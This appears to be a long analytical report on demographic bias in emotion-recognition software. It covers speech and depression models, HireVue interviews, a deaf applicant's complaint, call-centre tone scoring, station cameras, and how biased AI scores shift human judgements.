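Upadhyay and colleagues report figures that show some improvement in Mandarin, although they write that there was none. The demographic parity gap fell by 40%, but the equalized odds gap fell by only 9%, compared with 56% in English. Both Mandarin gaps were at least twice the English ones after the correction, so an audit in English would have been a poor guide to how the system treated Mandarin speakers.

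The reweighted model also barely worked in Mandarin. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, it scored 49.9% for men's anger and 58.4% for women's. In the paper's second set of results for the same kind of model, the order is reversed, with 53.0% for men and 45.4% for women. The direction of the gender gap in Mandarin may therefore be largely due to chance. It is clearer that the model worked poorly overall, which would affect everyone.

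### What a transcript adds

Many voice systems analyse the words as well as the sound. If the bias came from the sound alone, adding the words might reduce it. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested this on general-purpose models that accept speech, using 3,000 lines of dialogue from the English, Japanese and German versions of *Friends*. Each model chose among seven emotion labels, once from the speech alone and once with a correct transcript added.

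The table gives each result first without the transcript, then with it. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last column averages the gender gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy and F1.

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.3% → 30.8% | 9.8 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 2.1 | 5.5 → 4.4 |
| Voxtral Mini | 44.5% → 55.0% | 9.3 → 7.3 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 5.6 → 3.3 |
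| GPT-4o mini audio | 44.6% → 51.8% | 9.6 → 8.1 | 1.5 → 2.1 | 4.4 → 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.0% → 42.6% | 9.2 → 7.2 | 3.1 → 2.4 | 5.3 → 4.0 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 25.3% → 30.8% | 2.8 → 7.8 | 1.5 → 1.9 | 1.9 → 4.9 |

Adding a transcript made four of the five models more accurate but widened the average gender gap in two of those four. Without a transcript, Ultravox had the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy. The effect also varied by language. For GPT-4o mini audio, the transcript narrowed the average gap from 6.0 to 4.2 points in English but widened it from 3.7 to 6.0 in German and from 2.6 to 4.3 in Japanese.

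Some of these gaps may be noise. Pang and colleagues averaged the size of the gap over the emotions and ignored its direction, so chance differences do not cancel out. If a rare emotion had 50 test lines from each gender, and a model had a 50% chance of recognising each line regardless of gender, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 8 points, close to most of the true positive rate gaps in the table. Newer models have replaced these five, and real systems must work from imperfect transcripts.

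A transcript can also introduce its own bias, because ways of speaking differ between communities. The tweet study by Dorn and colleagues gives an idea of how large this bias is, although it tested text, not sound. They scored 875 tweets from Los Angeles for features of African American Vernacular English, such as the habitual "be" in "I be out every Friday", and compared tweets that had many of them with the rest.

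SpanEmo falsely reported anger in 60% of cases for tweets in the dialect, against 25% for other tweets, and other models showed the same tendency. GPT-4o mini made this error in only about 12% of cases overall, but it was 2.8 times as likely to make it on tweets in the dialect as on other tweets. For roberta-go-emotions, the error was 2.3 times as likely. GPT-4o mini rarely missed joy in general, but it did so four times as often in tweets rich in the dialect. A customer service system with these errors would mistake some cheerful callers for unhappy ones and some calm callers for angry ones.

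A very low threshold partly explains SpanEmo's high rates. The researchers counted an emotion as present if the model gave it a score of only 0.05 out of 1. A higher threshold would reduce false reports of anger in both groups of tweets, though not necessarily the ratio between the two rates. The choice of annotators probably did not create the gap. The dialect's speakers tended to see more anger in tweets than the other annotators did, so using their labels as the standard should have made false reports of anger rarer in the dialect.

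Dorn and colleagues also ran SpanEmo on 2.7 million tweets posted between 2010 and 2014. Predicted anger was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.27). The tweets had no human labels, so the correlation could reflect model error, real differences in what people wrote, or both.

If speech recognition gets a person's words wrong, an emotion model that relies on the transcript would judge words the person never said. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) notes that speech recognition often gets more than 30% of words wrong for people with moderate dysarthria, and more than 60% in severe cases. Lin and colleagues' survey cites evidence that commercial speech recognition used in scored job interviews is also less accurate for people speaking a second language.

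### Accent, age, hoarseness and speech disability

Direct tests of emotion recognition on these groups are few and small. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, recruited 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82, all native Danish speakers. Each said "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry and calm in turn. A model trained on English podcasts scored each recording for valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far the scores were from a target they had set for the intended emotion.

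The researchers found no significant differences between the age groups and took this as a sign of some robustness to age and language. But with only 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences. For anger in English, the average distance was 0.50 for teenagers and 0.59 for older adults, a difference of 0.09, while the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 0.23. The study also left out adults between 20 and 54, so it could not show whether the model worked less well for teenagers or older adults than for people in that age range.

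The conclusion about language is even weaker, because the reported significance tests compare age groups within each language, not English with Danish. Happy recordings were on average further from their target in Danish (0.58) than in English (0.50). The study offers only indirect evidence on accent, because it had no native English speakers for comparison.

In *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) studied English, Mandarin and Cantonese recordings and found that different languages and age groups require different speech features. They advise against applying a model trained on one language directly to another. Developers also have little data on older speakers. Borre and colleagues cite a count in which only five of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over.

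The closest thing to a test of hoarseness used artificial voices. In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) synthesised the same sentences in the same voices and changed only the voice quality, making it breathy or creaky while keeping pitch and timing constant. They then ran an emotion classifier on voices modelled on 40 American speakers. The classifier labelled breathy versions calm or neutral more often, and fearful or surprised less often. It labelled creaky versions fearful or happy less often.

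Since the words and the speaker were the same, the voice quality must have caused these shifts. If hoarseness has a similar effect, a system designed to detect distress could miss a frightened caller who has a sore throat. But a real hoarse voice differs from a synthetic breathy one in other ways, so this needs testing on patients.

The classifier also labelled female voices as fearful and surprised more often than male ones. The 95% interval for fear runs from about 6 to more than 600 times the odds for male voices, so the direction of this effect is much more certain than its size.

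Lameris and colleagues planned to include a commercial system, OpenAI's real-time speech interface, in a related test of how models respond to voice quality. They dropped it after a preliminary check in which they asked it for each speaker's gender and it answered "male" every time. They conclude that it was not detecting such properties of the voice. But OpenAI may have trained it not to infer personal traits, in which case the check would show little about what it can detect.

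The largest measured gap is between people with and without a speech disability. For *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database* (2023), Zhu, Duan and colleagues recorded 39 Chinese patients with dysarthria and 29 people without it expressing happiness, sadness, anger and a neutral state. Software recognised the emotion in 78% of the recordings from people without dysarthria and 60% of those from patients. This 18-point gap is wider than the one between young and older adults in Wang's test of facial models.

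Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the disease's effect on how patients express emotion. Human listeners might also struggle with these recordings, as raters did with older faces. But a score that matched their judgments would still be wrong about a patient who felt happy but could not sound happy.

### Voice screening for depression

Tests of depression screening have one advantage over most emotion tests because they usually compare a system's output with what the speakers themselves report feeling. Many use the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of eight symptoms and gives a score from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more suggests depression. However, groups may differ in how openly they answer.

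*Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, a review, describes a study of 61 older Koreans in which the acoustic features related to depression differed between women and men. A model trained mainly on one gender could therefore miss signs of depression in the other.

Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, trained simple models on recorded interviews and tested them on 24 women and 30 men. Their best model was right 82% of the time. To compare groups, they divided a model's error rate by that of a system that always gives the more common answer. A score of 1 means the model is no better than that system, and 0 means it makes no mistakes. The best model scored 0.64 for women and 0.40 for men.

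The apparent disadvantage for women is large, but the researchers caution that the groups are small. When they gave the same type of model other sets of acoustic features, the order of the two groups sometimes changed. One version scored 0.93 for women and 1.05 for men, and another scored 0.83 and 0.88. The measure also counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, as overall accuracy does.

Yang and colleagues tested for bias by race as well as gender in a related task, in which a model estimated the anxiety of 30 native English speakers from recordings of their speeches. The groups reported different levels of anxiety, and the model reproduced these differences only in part. A model can therefore fail a group by understating a real difference as well as by predicting one that doesn't exist. The model's accuracy varied between groups with no clear pattern, but the study included only three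 African American women and two Hispanic women, so it was unlikely to reveal one.

In the largest test, *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) evaluated a commercial model from Ellipsis Health on 2,007 recorded calls between members of US health plans and their case managers. The model combines the sound of the voice with a transcript. The researchers removed the part of each call in which the case manager went through a questionnaire, then compared the model's estimates with the answers.

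Ellipsis Health received the questionnaire scores for the final 671 calls only after it had submitted its estimates. This was a safeguard, but the test was not an independent audit, because the company's employees are among the authors and it processed the recordings. The model's agreement with the scores on these calls was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its estimates were off by about 4 points on average, nearly the width of one of the questionnaire's 5-point severity bands.

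Agreement in the two parts of the data ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 across groups defined by age, sex and the social vulnerability of the person's neighbourhood. Karlin and colleagues conclude that the model maintained its performance across these groups. That is better evidence than exists for most vocal products, but similar agreement does not guarantee similar rates of missed depression or false alarms. The calls came with data on age, sex and postcode but not race, accent or speech disability, so the study could not compare people by those last three characteristics.

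## How a skewed score becomes a harmful decision

Employers usually buy scores to make decisions, and the simplest way to do that is to set a cut-off. Applicants above it go on to the next round, and the employer rejects the rest. A cut-off can turn a modest difference between two groups' average scores into a large difference in what happens to their members.

Suppose software scores two groups of applicants, A and B, who would do a job equally well. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A random member of group B still outscores a random member of group A 42% of the time. If the cut-off is c standard deviations above group A's average, the share of applicants who pass is 1 − Φ(c) in group A and 1 − Φ(c + 0.3) in group B, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below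 x.

| Share of group A passed | Share of group B passed | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 |
| 80% | 70.6% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.43 |

The stricter the cut-off, the worse group B does by comparison. An employer that uses software to reduce thousands of applicants to a shortlist is applying a strict cut-off, like those near the bottom of this table.

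In the United States, the usual test is the four-fifths rule, a guideline associated with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). A selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's can count as evidence of "adverse impact", according to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), the video-interview company's account of how its scoring works. With a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, even a cut-off that passes half of group A fails this test, and the employer would have to pass about 60% of group A to meet it. At a cut-off that passes 10% of group A, a shift of only 0.12 standard deviations brings the ratio of pass rates down to 0.8. HireVue's claim that small group differences in scores are likely to produce highly similar pass rates is therefore true of lenient cut-offs but not of strict ones.

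The guideline compares only selection rates, which makes it a version of demographic parity, so a lottery would satisfy it. With few applicants, chance alone can produce a violation. If an employer passes 5 of 50 people from one group and 3 of 50 from another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6, but a difference of two people is weak evidence of bias. HireVue says it also runs significance tests, which help account for small samples.

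The guideline also compares pass rates, but some scores are used to single out people for correction. In the first row of the table, the pass rates are close, with a ratio of 0.93, but 10% of group A and 16.3% of group B fall below the cut-off. If a manager reprimands everyone below it, members of group B are 1.6 times as likely as members of group A to be reprimanded.

### Facial analysis in job interviews

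HireVue records applicants answering set questions on video, and its software scores the answers for employers. By early 2021 the company had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers, according to the human resources association SHRM. Employers mostly used the software to screen applicants at the start of high-volume hiring.

Until 2020, HireVue's interview score took account of facial movements such as smiling and furrowing the brow. HireVue said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of the score and language the rest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a complaint about the company with the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. EPIC's case summary, *In re HireVue*, cites the company's claim to collect tens of thousands of data points from each interview, including a candidate's intonation and "emotions".

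This system's final output was a prediction of success in a job, rather than the name of an emotion as in a typical affect recognition system, and this affects where bias could enter. EPIC objected that HireVue built its models from data on each employer's top performers. If an employer had mostly promoted people who smile in a certain way, a model could learn to favour that smile even if no rater had mislabelled a face.

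The 10% to 30% share limits how much damage a biased facial component could do by itself. Suppose that the facial and language parts are unrelated and equally spread out, that the facial part counts for 30%, and that it places group B 0.3 standard deviations too low while the language part is fair. The combined score then puts group B lower by

(0.3 × 0.3) / √(0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations.

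A cut-off that passes 10% of group A would pass 8.1% of group B, just inside the four-fifths guideline, but one that passes 5% of group A would pass 3.9% of group B, just outside it. With a weight of 10%, the shift would be 0.03, which hardly any employer would notice. The size of the bias in this example is invented, and a larger bias would do more harm.

Recruiters at the hiring company acted on the results. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, told SHRM that employers generally saw candidates sorted into tiers by their likelihood of success, not individual scores. Tiers also have cut-offs. A recruiter who watches only the top tier's videos in effect lets the software reject everyone else, although HireVue stresses that the employer always makes the final decision.

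EPIC alleged that HireVue invaded candidates' privacy by secretly analyzing their biometric data, and that people lost job opportunities because of unproven scores they could neither see nor challenge. In its summary, EPIC does not name any applicant who was denied a job because of the facial component, or give pass rates by group. Its charge of bias rests on how HireVue built the models, which is a reason to suspect unequal treatment but does not measure it.

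HireVue announced in January 2021 that it was dropping visual analysis. EPIC (2021) noted that the announcement came a year after its complaint and that the company had acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue gave a different main reason. In the announcement, *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did, and that it added no significant predictive power to an analysis of language. According to SHRM, the company had already discontinued the feature in March 2020. Parker said visual analysis had come to contribute so little that it "wasn't worth the concern".

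HireVue did not concede that the facial component was biased. But if its finding is right, scoring many candidates partly on their faces gave employers little or no benefit, so even a small difference between groups would have been hard to justify.

At the same time, the company released an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. Zuloaga quoted its conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". SHRM reported that the auditors had examined one representative pre-built assessment for early-career applicants, not HireVue's algorithms as a whole. The audit therefore does not show how the facial component treated different groups across the company's many customised models.

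In early 2021 HireVue's software still gave a small weight to pauses and tone of voice, and the company was reviewing both for bias. By 2025 the software scored only a transcript of the candidate's words, according to HireVue's explainability statement, and candidates could choose to have a recruiter rate their answers instead.

### A deaf applicant and speech recognition

HireVue faced a second complaint in March 2025, this time together with the financial software company Intuit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch and two partners filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. Public Justice, one of the partners, announced the filing in *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025). The complaint concerns speech recognition and captioning, and does not allege that anyone scored the applicant's face or emotions.

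The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. She had worked for Intuit during tax seasons since 2019, earned a bonus every year and led a team of tax staff. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. The application included a HireVue video interview with about a dozen questions.

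D.K. asked for a human captioner so she could follow the spoken instructions and questions. According to the ACLU, Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles instead, but she found no option for them and had to rely on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August, and in September she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". The return address and generic wording led her to believe that HireVue's automated analysis had produced the feedback.

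The ACLU alleges that Intuit unlawfully refused the captioning. It also alleges that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to mistranscribe D.K., which would have lowered her score, and that such software is likely to work worse for speakers of Indigenous dialects of English. It therefore claims discrimination by race as well as disability. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but it cites no score or transcript from D.K.'s own interview.

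Both companies called the complaint entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, there was no automated score for a bad transcript to distort, and that part of the case fails. The dispute over captioning would remain, because it does not depend on how anyone scored the answers.

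An earlier episode in the complaint shows more directly how a faulty score can change someone's job. In D.K.'s first year, other software at Intuit measured how closely staff followed their scripts on customer calls, and it gave her low marks. According to the ACLU, she and her manager worked out that the software failed to recognise some of her words and counted them as departures from the script. Supervisors told her nothing could be done to measure her more accurately. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well.

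Again, this is one side's account, and the software analyzed words rather than emotions. But an affect recognition system that relies on a transcript could fail in the same way. Average accuracy would not reveal the problem, because few applicants are deaf. HireVue reports that its transcription supplier gets 7% to 10% of words wrong for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, a much lower rate than the alternatives it tested. A far higher error rate for deaf speakers would barely change those averages.

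### Tone and empathy scores in call centres

In summer 2024, the health insurer and hospital operator Kaiser Permanente began testing a tool that tried to assess empathy and tone in the voices of its advice nurses and their patients. This account comes from nurses interviewed for The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*. Nurses petitioned for more transparency and a say in decisions about such tools, and the test ended that November. Managers told union representatives that it might return.

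One nurse, speaking anonymously, said that the software did not understand the job and "would grade us wrong all the time". Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, said that colleagues already felt harassed by surveillance and that the plan to grade calls with AI made it worse. Debru Carthan, a radiologist who sits on a union technology committee, had no scores to compare but worried that the tone detector could discriminate against nurses from different cultures.

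The nurses' accounts are evidence of distress and of what they saw as errors, but they do not establish that the errors affected any group more than others or that Kaiser disciplined anyone over an empathy score. Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tool but said that people review the output of its call centre software.

Nurses described meetings with managers about the length of their calls, and The Markup reports their claim that call time counts toward monthly performance scores. Kaiser denies assessing staff on average call time. If the nurses are right, scores for call time and empathy could work against each other. One nurse wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned she was dying, but cut the conversation short for fear of a reprimand. Empathy software might correctly detect a lack of warmth in that call, but give the nurse a low score for something time pressure had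 caused. Calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more, so nurses who handle many of them could be at a greater disadvantage.

In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, said she had struggled with technology designed to score her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. Johnson does not name the technology or say when she used it, so it may not be the tool from the 2024 trial. He also does not give her scores or describe any consequences. Her account is plausible because an emotion classifier's output changed when researchers made synthetic voices breathy or creaky, though nobody has published a comparable test of empathy scores and hoarseness.

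The California Federation of Labor Unions says that software from Cogito monitored call centre workers' tone at the insurers MetLife and Humana and gave supervisors a report on who had been prompted most often to change it. *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill the federation sponsored, reproduces this claim. The federation also warns that such tools may wrongly tag some forms of speech as aggressive, but it gives no figures for any group.

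Counting prompts over many calls would make a small bias much more visible in the ranking. Suppose the software gives needless prompts in 2% of calls by workers in group A and 4% of calls by workers in group B, and the workers are otherwise identical. The difference hardly matters on a single call, since at least 96% of calls in either group have no needless prompt. After 800 calls, about a month's work at 40 calls a day, workers in group A would average 16 needless prompts and workers in group B would average 32. Each worker's total would typically differ from the group average by only about four to six, so a randomly chosen worker in group B would have more prompts than one in group A about 99% of the time. A supervisor who spoke to the workers with the most prompts would speak almost entirely to workers in group B.

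Averaging many raters' judgments has the same effect, removing random error but keeping any bias the raters share. A longer record makes the ranking look more reliable, and it is in the sense that repeating the exercise next month would produce nearly the same order.

The harm a skewed score does depends largely on how an employer uses it. A wrong prompt does little harm if only the worker sees it and can ignore it. Business groups that opposed the California bill defended tools that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving, but accepted that some limits might be appropriate when employers use a tool to take action against a worker. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that the state has since banned the use of AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states.

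### Cameras at railway stations

In hiring and call centres, the score describes a known person, while in public places it may describe a crowd. Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras at major stations in 2022. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request.

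*Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports that the cameras photographed passengers at ticket barriers in stations such as London Euston, Leeds and Reading. The documents describe a system that could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry. Network Rail wrote that it could use this to "measure satisfaction" and to increase income from advertising and shops. The trial also covered problems such as trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors.

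Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) reports that eight stations took part in the trial and that some systems analysed passengers' age, gender and emotions. A Network Rail spokesperson told the PA news agency that the company did not analyse emotions but did send images to Amazon's Rekognition software to estimate gender and age range. It has since ended that part of the programme.

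The documents show what the system could do and how Network Rail considered using it, but not whether anyone ever ran the emotion analysis on passengers. Nobody has alleged that staff stopped, searched or refused travel to a passenger because of an emotion score. In a complaint to the Information Commissioner, Big Brother Watch alleged harm to the privacy of people who did not know about the trial.

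Biased scores could still mislead an operator that looked only at totals. Suppose software misreads 10% of younger passengers' neutral faces as unhappy and 20% of older passengers' neutral faces. If everyone is calm, a station where a fifth of passengers are older would appear to have 12% unhappy customers, and one where half are older would appear to have 15%. A manager might spend money fixing the second station, or reprimand its staff, over a difference that came from the passengers' ages. No individual passenger would have suffered a wrong decision or had a reason to complain.

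### The effort of performing for software

People who know that software is scoring them can try to act in ways that raise their score. Sociologists use the term emotional labour for managing feelings and expressions as part of a job, and call centre staff did a lot of it before anyone scored their voices.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023). The workers saw emotion AI as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers concluded that it may enforce an employer's demands for emotional labour, and that workers may also perform emotions to keep their real ones private. If so, the software changes the expressions it measures, and a cheerful score might mean that a worker was content or was only good at sounding content.

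*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, covers more people in less depth. They analysed written answers from 395 US adults about the benefits and risks of being subject to emotion AI at work. Some respondents hoped that it would improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but concerns outweighed these hopes. Respondents worried about harm to their employment and more bias against people already at a disadvantage because of race, gender, disability or mental health. Some expected to comply by performing the right emotions, and others expected to refuse, for example by quitting. Because respondents mostly described what they expected to happen, their answers are better evidence of how workers would respond than of how often such harms occur.

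Biased scores would distribute this effort unequally. A Black employee would have to smile broadly whenever the camera was on to avoid the gap that Rhue found in Microsoft's service. The gap might then be missing from the employer's records because the employee had closed it by smiling. Some people cannot adjust at all. Choosing warmer words, for example, would not remove the hoarseness from a worker's voice.

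Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University surveyed call centre workers in four developed countries in 2023. According to The Markup's summary, workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said that AI tools made their jobs more stressful. The survey covered all kinds of AI monitoring, so it can't isolate the effect of emotion scores. The link may also arise partly because employers with stressful call centres buy more software.

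### Would human judges be fairer?

Vendors reply that interviewers and managers are biased too. HireVue argues that bias in human interviews is well documented, that two interviewers may judge the same candidate differently, and that one interviewer's verdict may vary with the time of day. Its software gives everyone the same questions and scores every answer by the same rules. Parker told SHRM that no company could manually interview 1,000 people the same way. Some critics accept part of this argument. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who welcomed the end of facial analysis, told SHRM that a return to screening applications manually "would be ludicrous".

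The criticism of human judges is fair. Prospective teachers in Halberstadt's studies wrongly saw anger in Black children more often than in white children, and nothing suggests that managers don't make the same mistake. But consistent scoring only stops a candidate's result from depending on who conducts the interview. Software can score consistently and still take 0.3 standard deviations off the score of everyone in group B.

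HireVue trains its current interview models on ratings by about 60 trained people, two or three of whom rate each answer. It reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the models' scores and the ratings, and describes the scores as highly similar to an expert's but without the unconscious bias. It is hard to prove both claims together, because a model that reproduces the ratings will also reproduce any bias the raters share, unless something in the training removes it. HireVue says that its training method reduces differences between groups, but the ratings alone cannot show whether this removes a bias or hides a real difference in the answers.

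Human interviewers' judgments vary, which also gives a rejected candidate another chance. The earlier cut-off passes 10% of group A and 5.7% of group B. If each candidate applies to ten employers with those pass rates, and the ten decisions are independent, 65% of group A and 44% of group B pass at least once, a ratio of 0.68. If all ten employers use the same model and it gives a candidate the same score every time, the figures stay at 10% and 5.7%, a ratio of 0.57. Real cases lie somewhere between. Interviewers share stereotypes, so their decisions are not independent, and Parker said that HireVue had thousands of customised models that were not interchangeable. However, a company can correct a fault in one model for everyone at once, which is harder to do with ten interviewers.

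Some audits of facial systems compare software directly with people, and in a few of these comparisons the software did worse. Crowdworkers, for example, recognised anger equally often in Black and white men, while two commercial services scored the same two groups differently. But the crowdworkers were strangers naming posed expressions, so an employer choosing between software and a trained interviewer still needs a comparison of those two.

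Such a test would give the same recorded interviews to the software and to trained interviewers who use a fixed rating scale. Both would have to pass the same share of candidates, because otherwise the stricter one would tend to look more biased, as the table of cut-offs shows. The researchers could also alter some recordings to change only the speaker's accent or voice quality. Any difference in scores between the original and altered versions would then come from the voice.

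Finding out who was right is harder. Agreement with human raters can't be the test, because their judgments are among those being tested. For a job, the natural standard is later performance, but an employer normally observes that only in the people it hires. To use that standard, it would have to hire some candidates at random, whatever their scores, and then measure something less open to prejudice than a supervisor's opinion, such as the number of cases they resolve. For an emotion score, the standard would be what the speakers said they felt at the time.

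The test would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 600 candidates from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 10% and 5.7% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the software's gap with the interviewers' gap could take more candidates. An employer that screens thousands of people a day could run a test this large, but a firm that hires 20 people a year could not. Since HireVue says that the employer always makes the final decision, the test should also include a third group, made up of interviewers who see the software's result before they give their own.

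## How biased emotion scores change the people who use them

A manager can overrule a wrong emotion score, but working with hundreds of scores may change how the manager reads people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. The main experiment tracked a bias as it passed from one group of people to a neural network, and from the network to other people.

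### Learning to see more sadness

Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs in 50 steps, so they knew the right answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot trained an image network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them more sad. It classified 65.33% as more sad. A version trained on the correct answers was right 96% of the time and almost unbiased, so the bias came from the answers used in training. The researchers then trained two more versions on labels that were "more sad" 53% of the time. The bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but when they were otherwise random,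 the network classified every array as more sad, amplifying the bias as in the earlier example of ambiguous faces.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For another 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They changed it in 32.72% of disagreements, although the network was only slightly more accurate than the people who had supplied its training labels (66% compared with 63%).

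Participants also began answering "more sad" more often before they had seen the network's answer for an array, so they can't have been copying it. The share of "more sad" among these initial answers rose from 50.72% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.44% in the last. By then, participants had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias.

Three control groups, also of 50 people each, separated the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI.

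| Source of the answers | Described to participants as | Changed their answer when it disagreed | "More sad" before seeing the answer, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Like the network, the people who supplied the answers in the last two rows had studied the first group's answers, but they did not amplify the bias. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time. Whether participants gave up their answer on a particular array depended mostly on the description, while the change in their first answers depended on both the description and the source.

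Telling people that advice comes from an AI rather than a person doesn't always change how much they follow it. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people judging whether faces were real or synthetic followed advice attributed to an AI no more than advice attributed to a person. They followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice.

Glickman and Sharot also tested an accurate algorithm, using moving dots instead of faces. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots moved to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points on average raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a separate group that worked only with this algorithm, and for longer, the bias reached 5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm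 had influenced them more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally.

The main limit of the emotion experiment is that it tested a bias towards sadness, not a bias against a demographic group. Participants could adopt this bias by answering "more sad" slightly more often across all arrays. To adopt a bias against one group, they would have to judge only that group's faces differently. The researchers also did not test how long the effect lasts, and seeing 12 faces for half a second gives people less information than a manager gets from watching one employee.

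### A skewed score beside a video

In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), Futami, Yanase and colleagues showed Japanese students a 30-second video twice. The second time, the video appeared beside a deliberately skewed emotion score from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). After each viewing, the students used a 10-point scale to rate the emotions, facial expressions, and words and actions of the person in the video.

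In the first test, 44 students watched a politician attacking an opponent. One group saw scores between 0 and 10, and the other saw scores between 40 and 60. Afterwards, the first group rated her more negatively than the second, but neither group's ratings had changed significantly since the first viewing. In the second test, 36 students watched a cheerful runner. Scores of 40 to 60 significantly lowered their ratings, but scores of 90 to 100 did not significantly raise them. In the last test, 17 students watched a neutral-looking job interviewer. Their ratings rose after they saw scores of 90 to 100, but the test had no comparison group, so seeing the video again may have been enough to cause the change.

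The ratings of words and actions tended to move in the same direction as the ratings of emotion. If this holds in hiring, an applicant whom software wrongly scores as angry may also seem to give worse answers. However, the significance tests appear to treat each student's six ratings as if they came from six different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The study also could not compare demographic groups, because each video featured a single person.

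### Bias about social groups

Of Glickman and Sharot's other experiments, the one with the image generator Stable Diffusion bears most directly on social groups. They asked 100 people, over many trials, which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. The faces were those of a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman. Half of the participants then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and the other half saw abstract patterns. Among those who saw the managers, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among those who saw the patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants knew what the images were meant to show, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. The experiment also tested judgments about occupation, not emotion.

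*Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder* (Rhue, 2019) tested Face++, a commercial service whose emotion scores Rhue had already audited. Face++ estimated the beauty and age of 26 Miss America contestants from photographs, and its scores varied with skin tone. Online workers then rated the same photographs. Those who did not see the software's scores showed no bias by skin tone, but those who saw its beauty scores did. The bias in its age estimates did not carry over to the workers' ratings.

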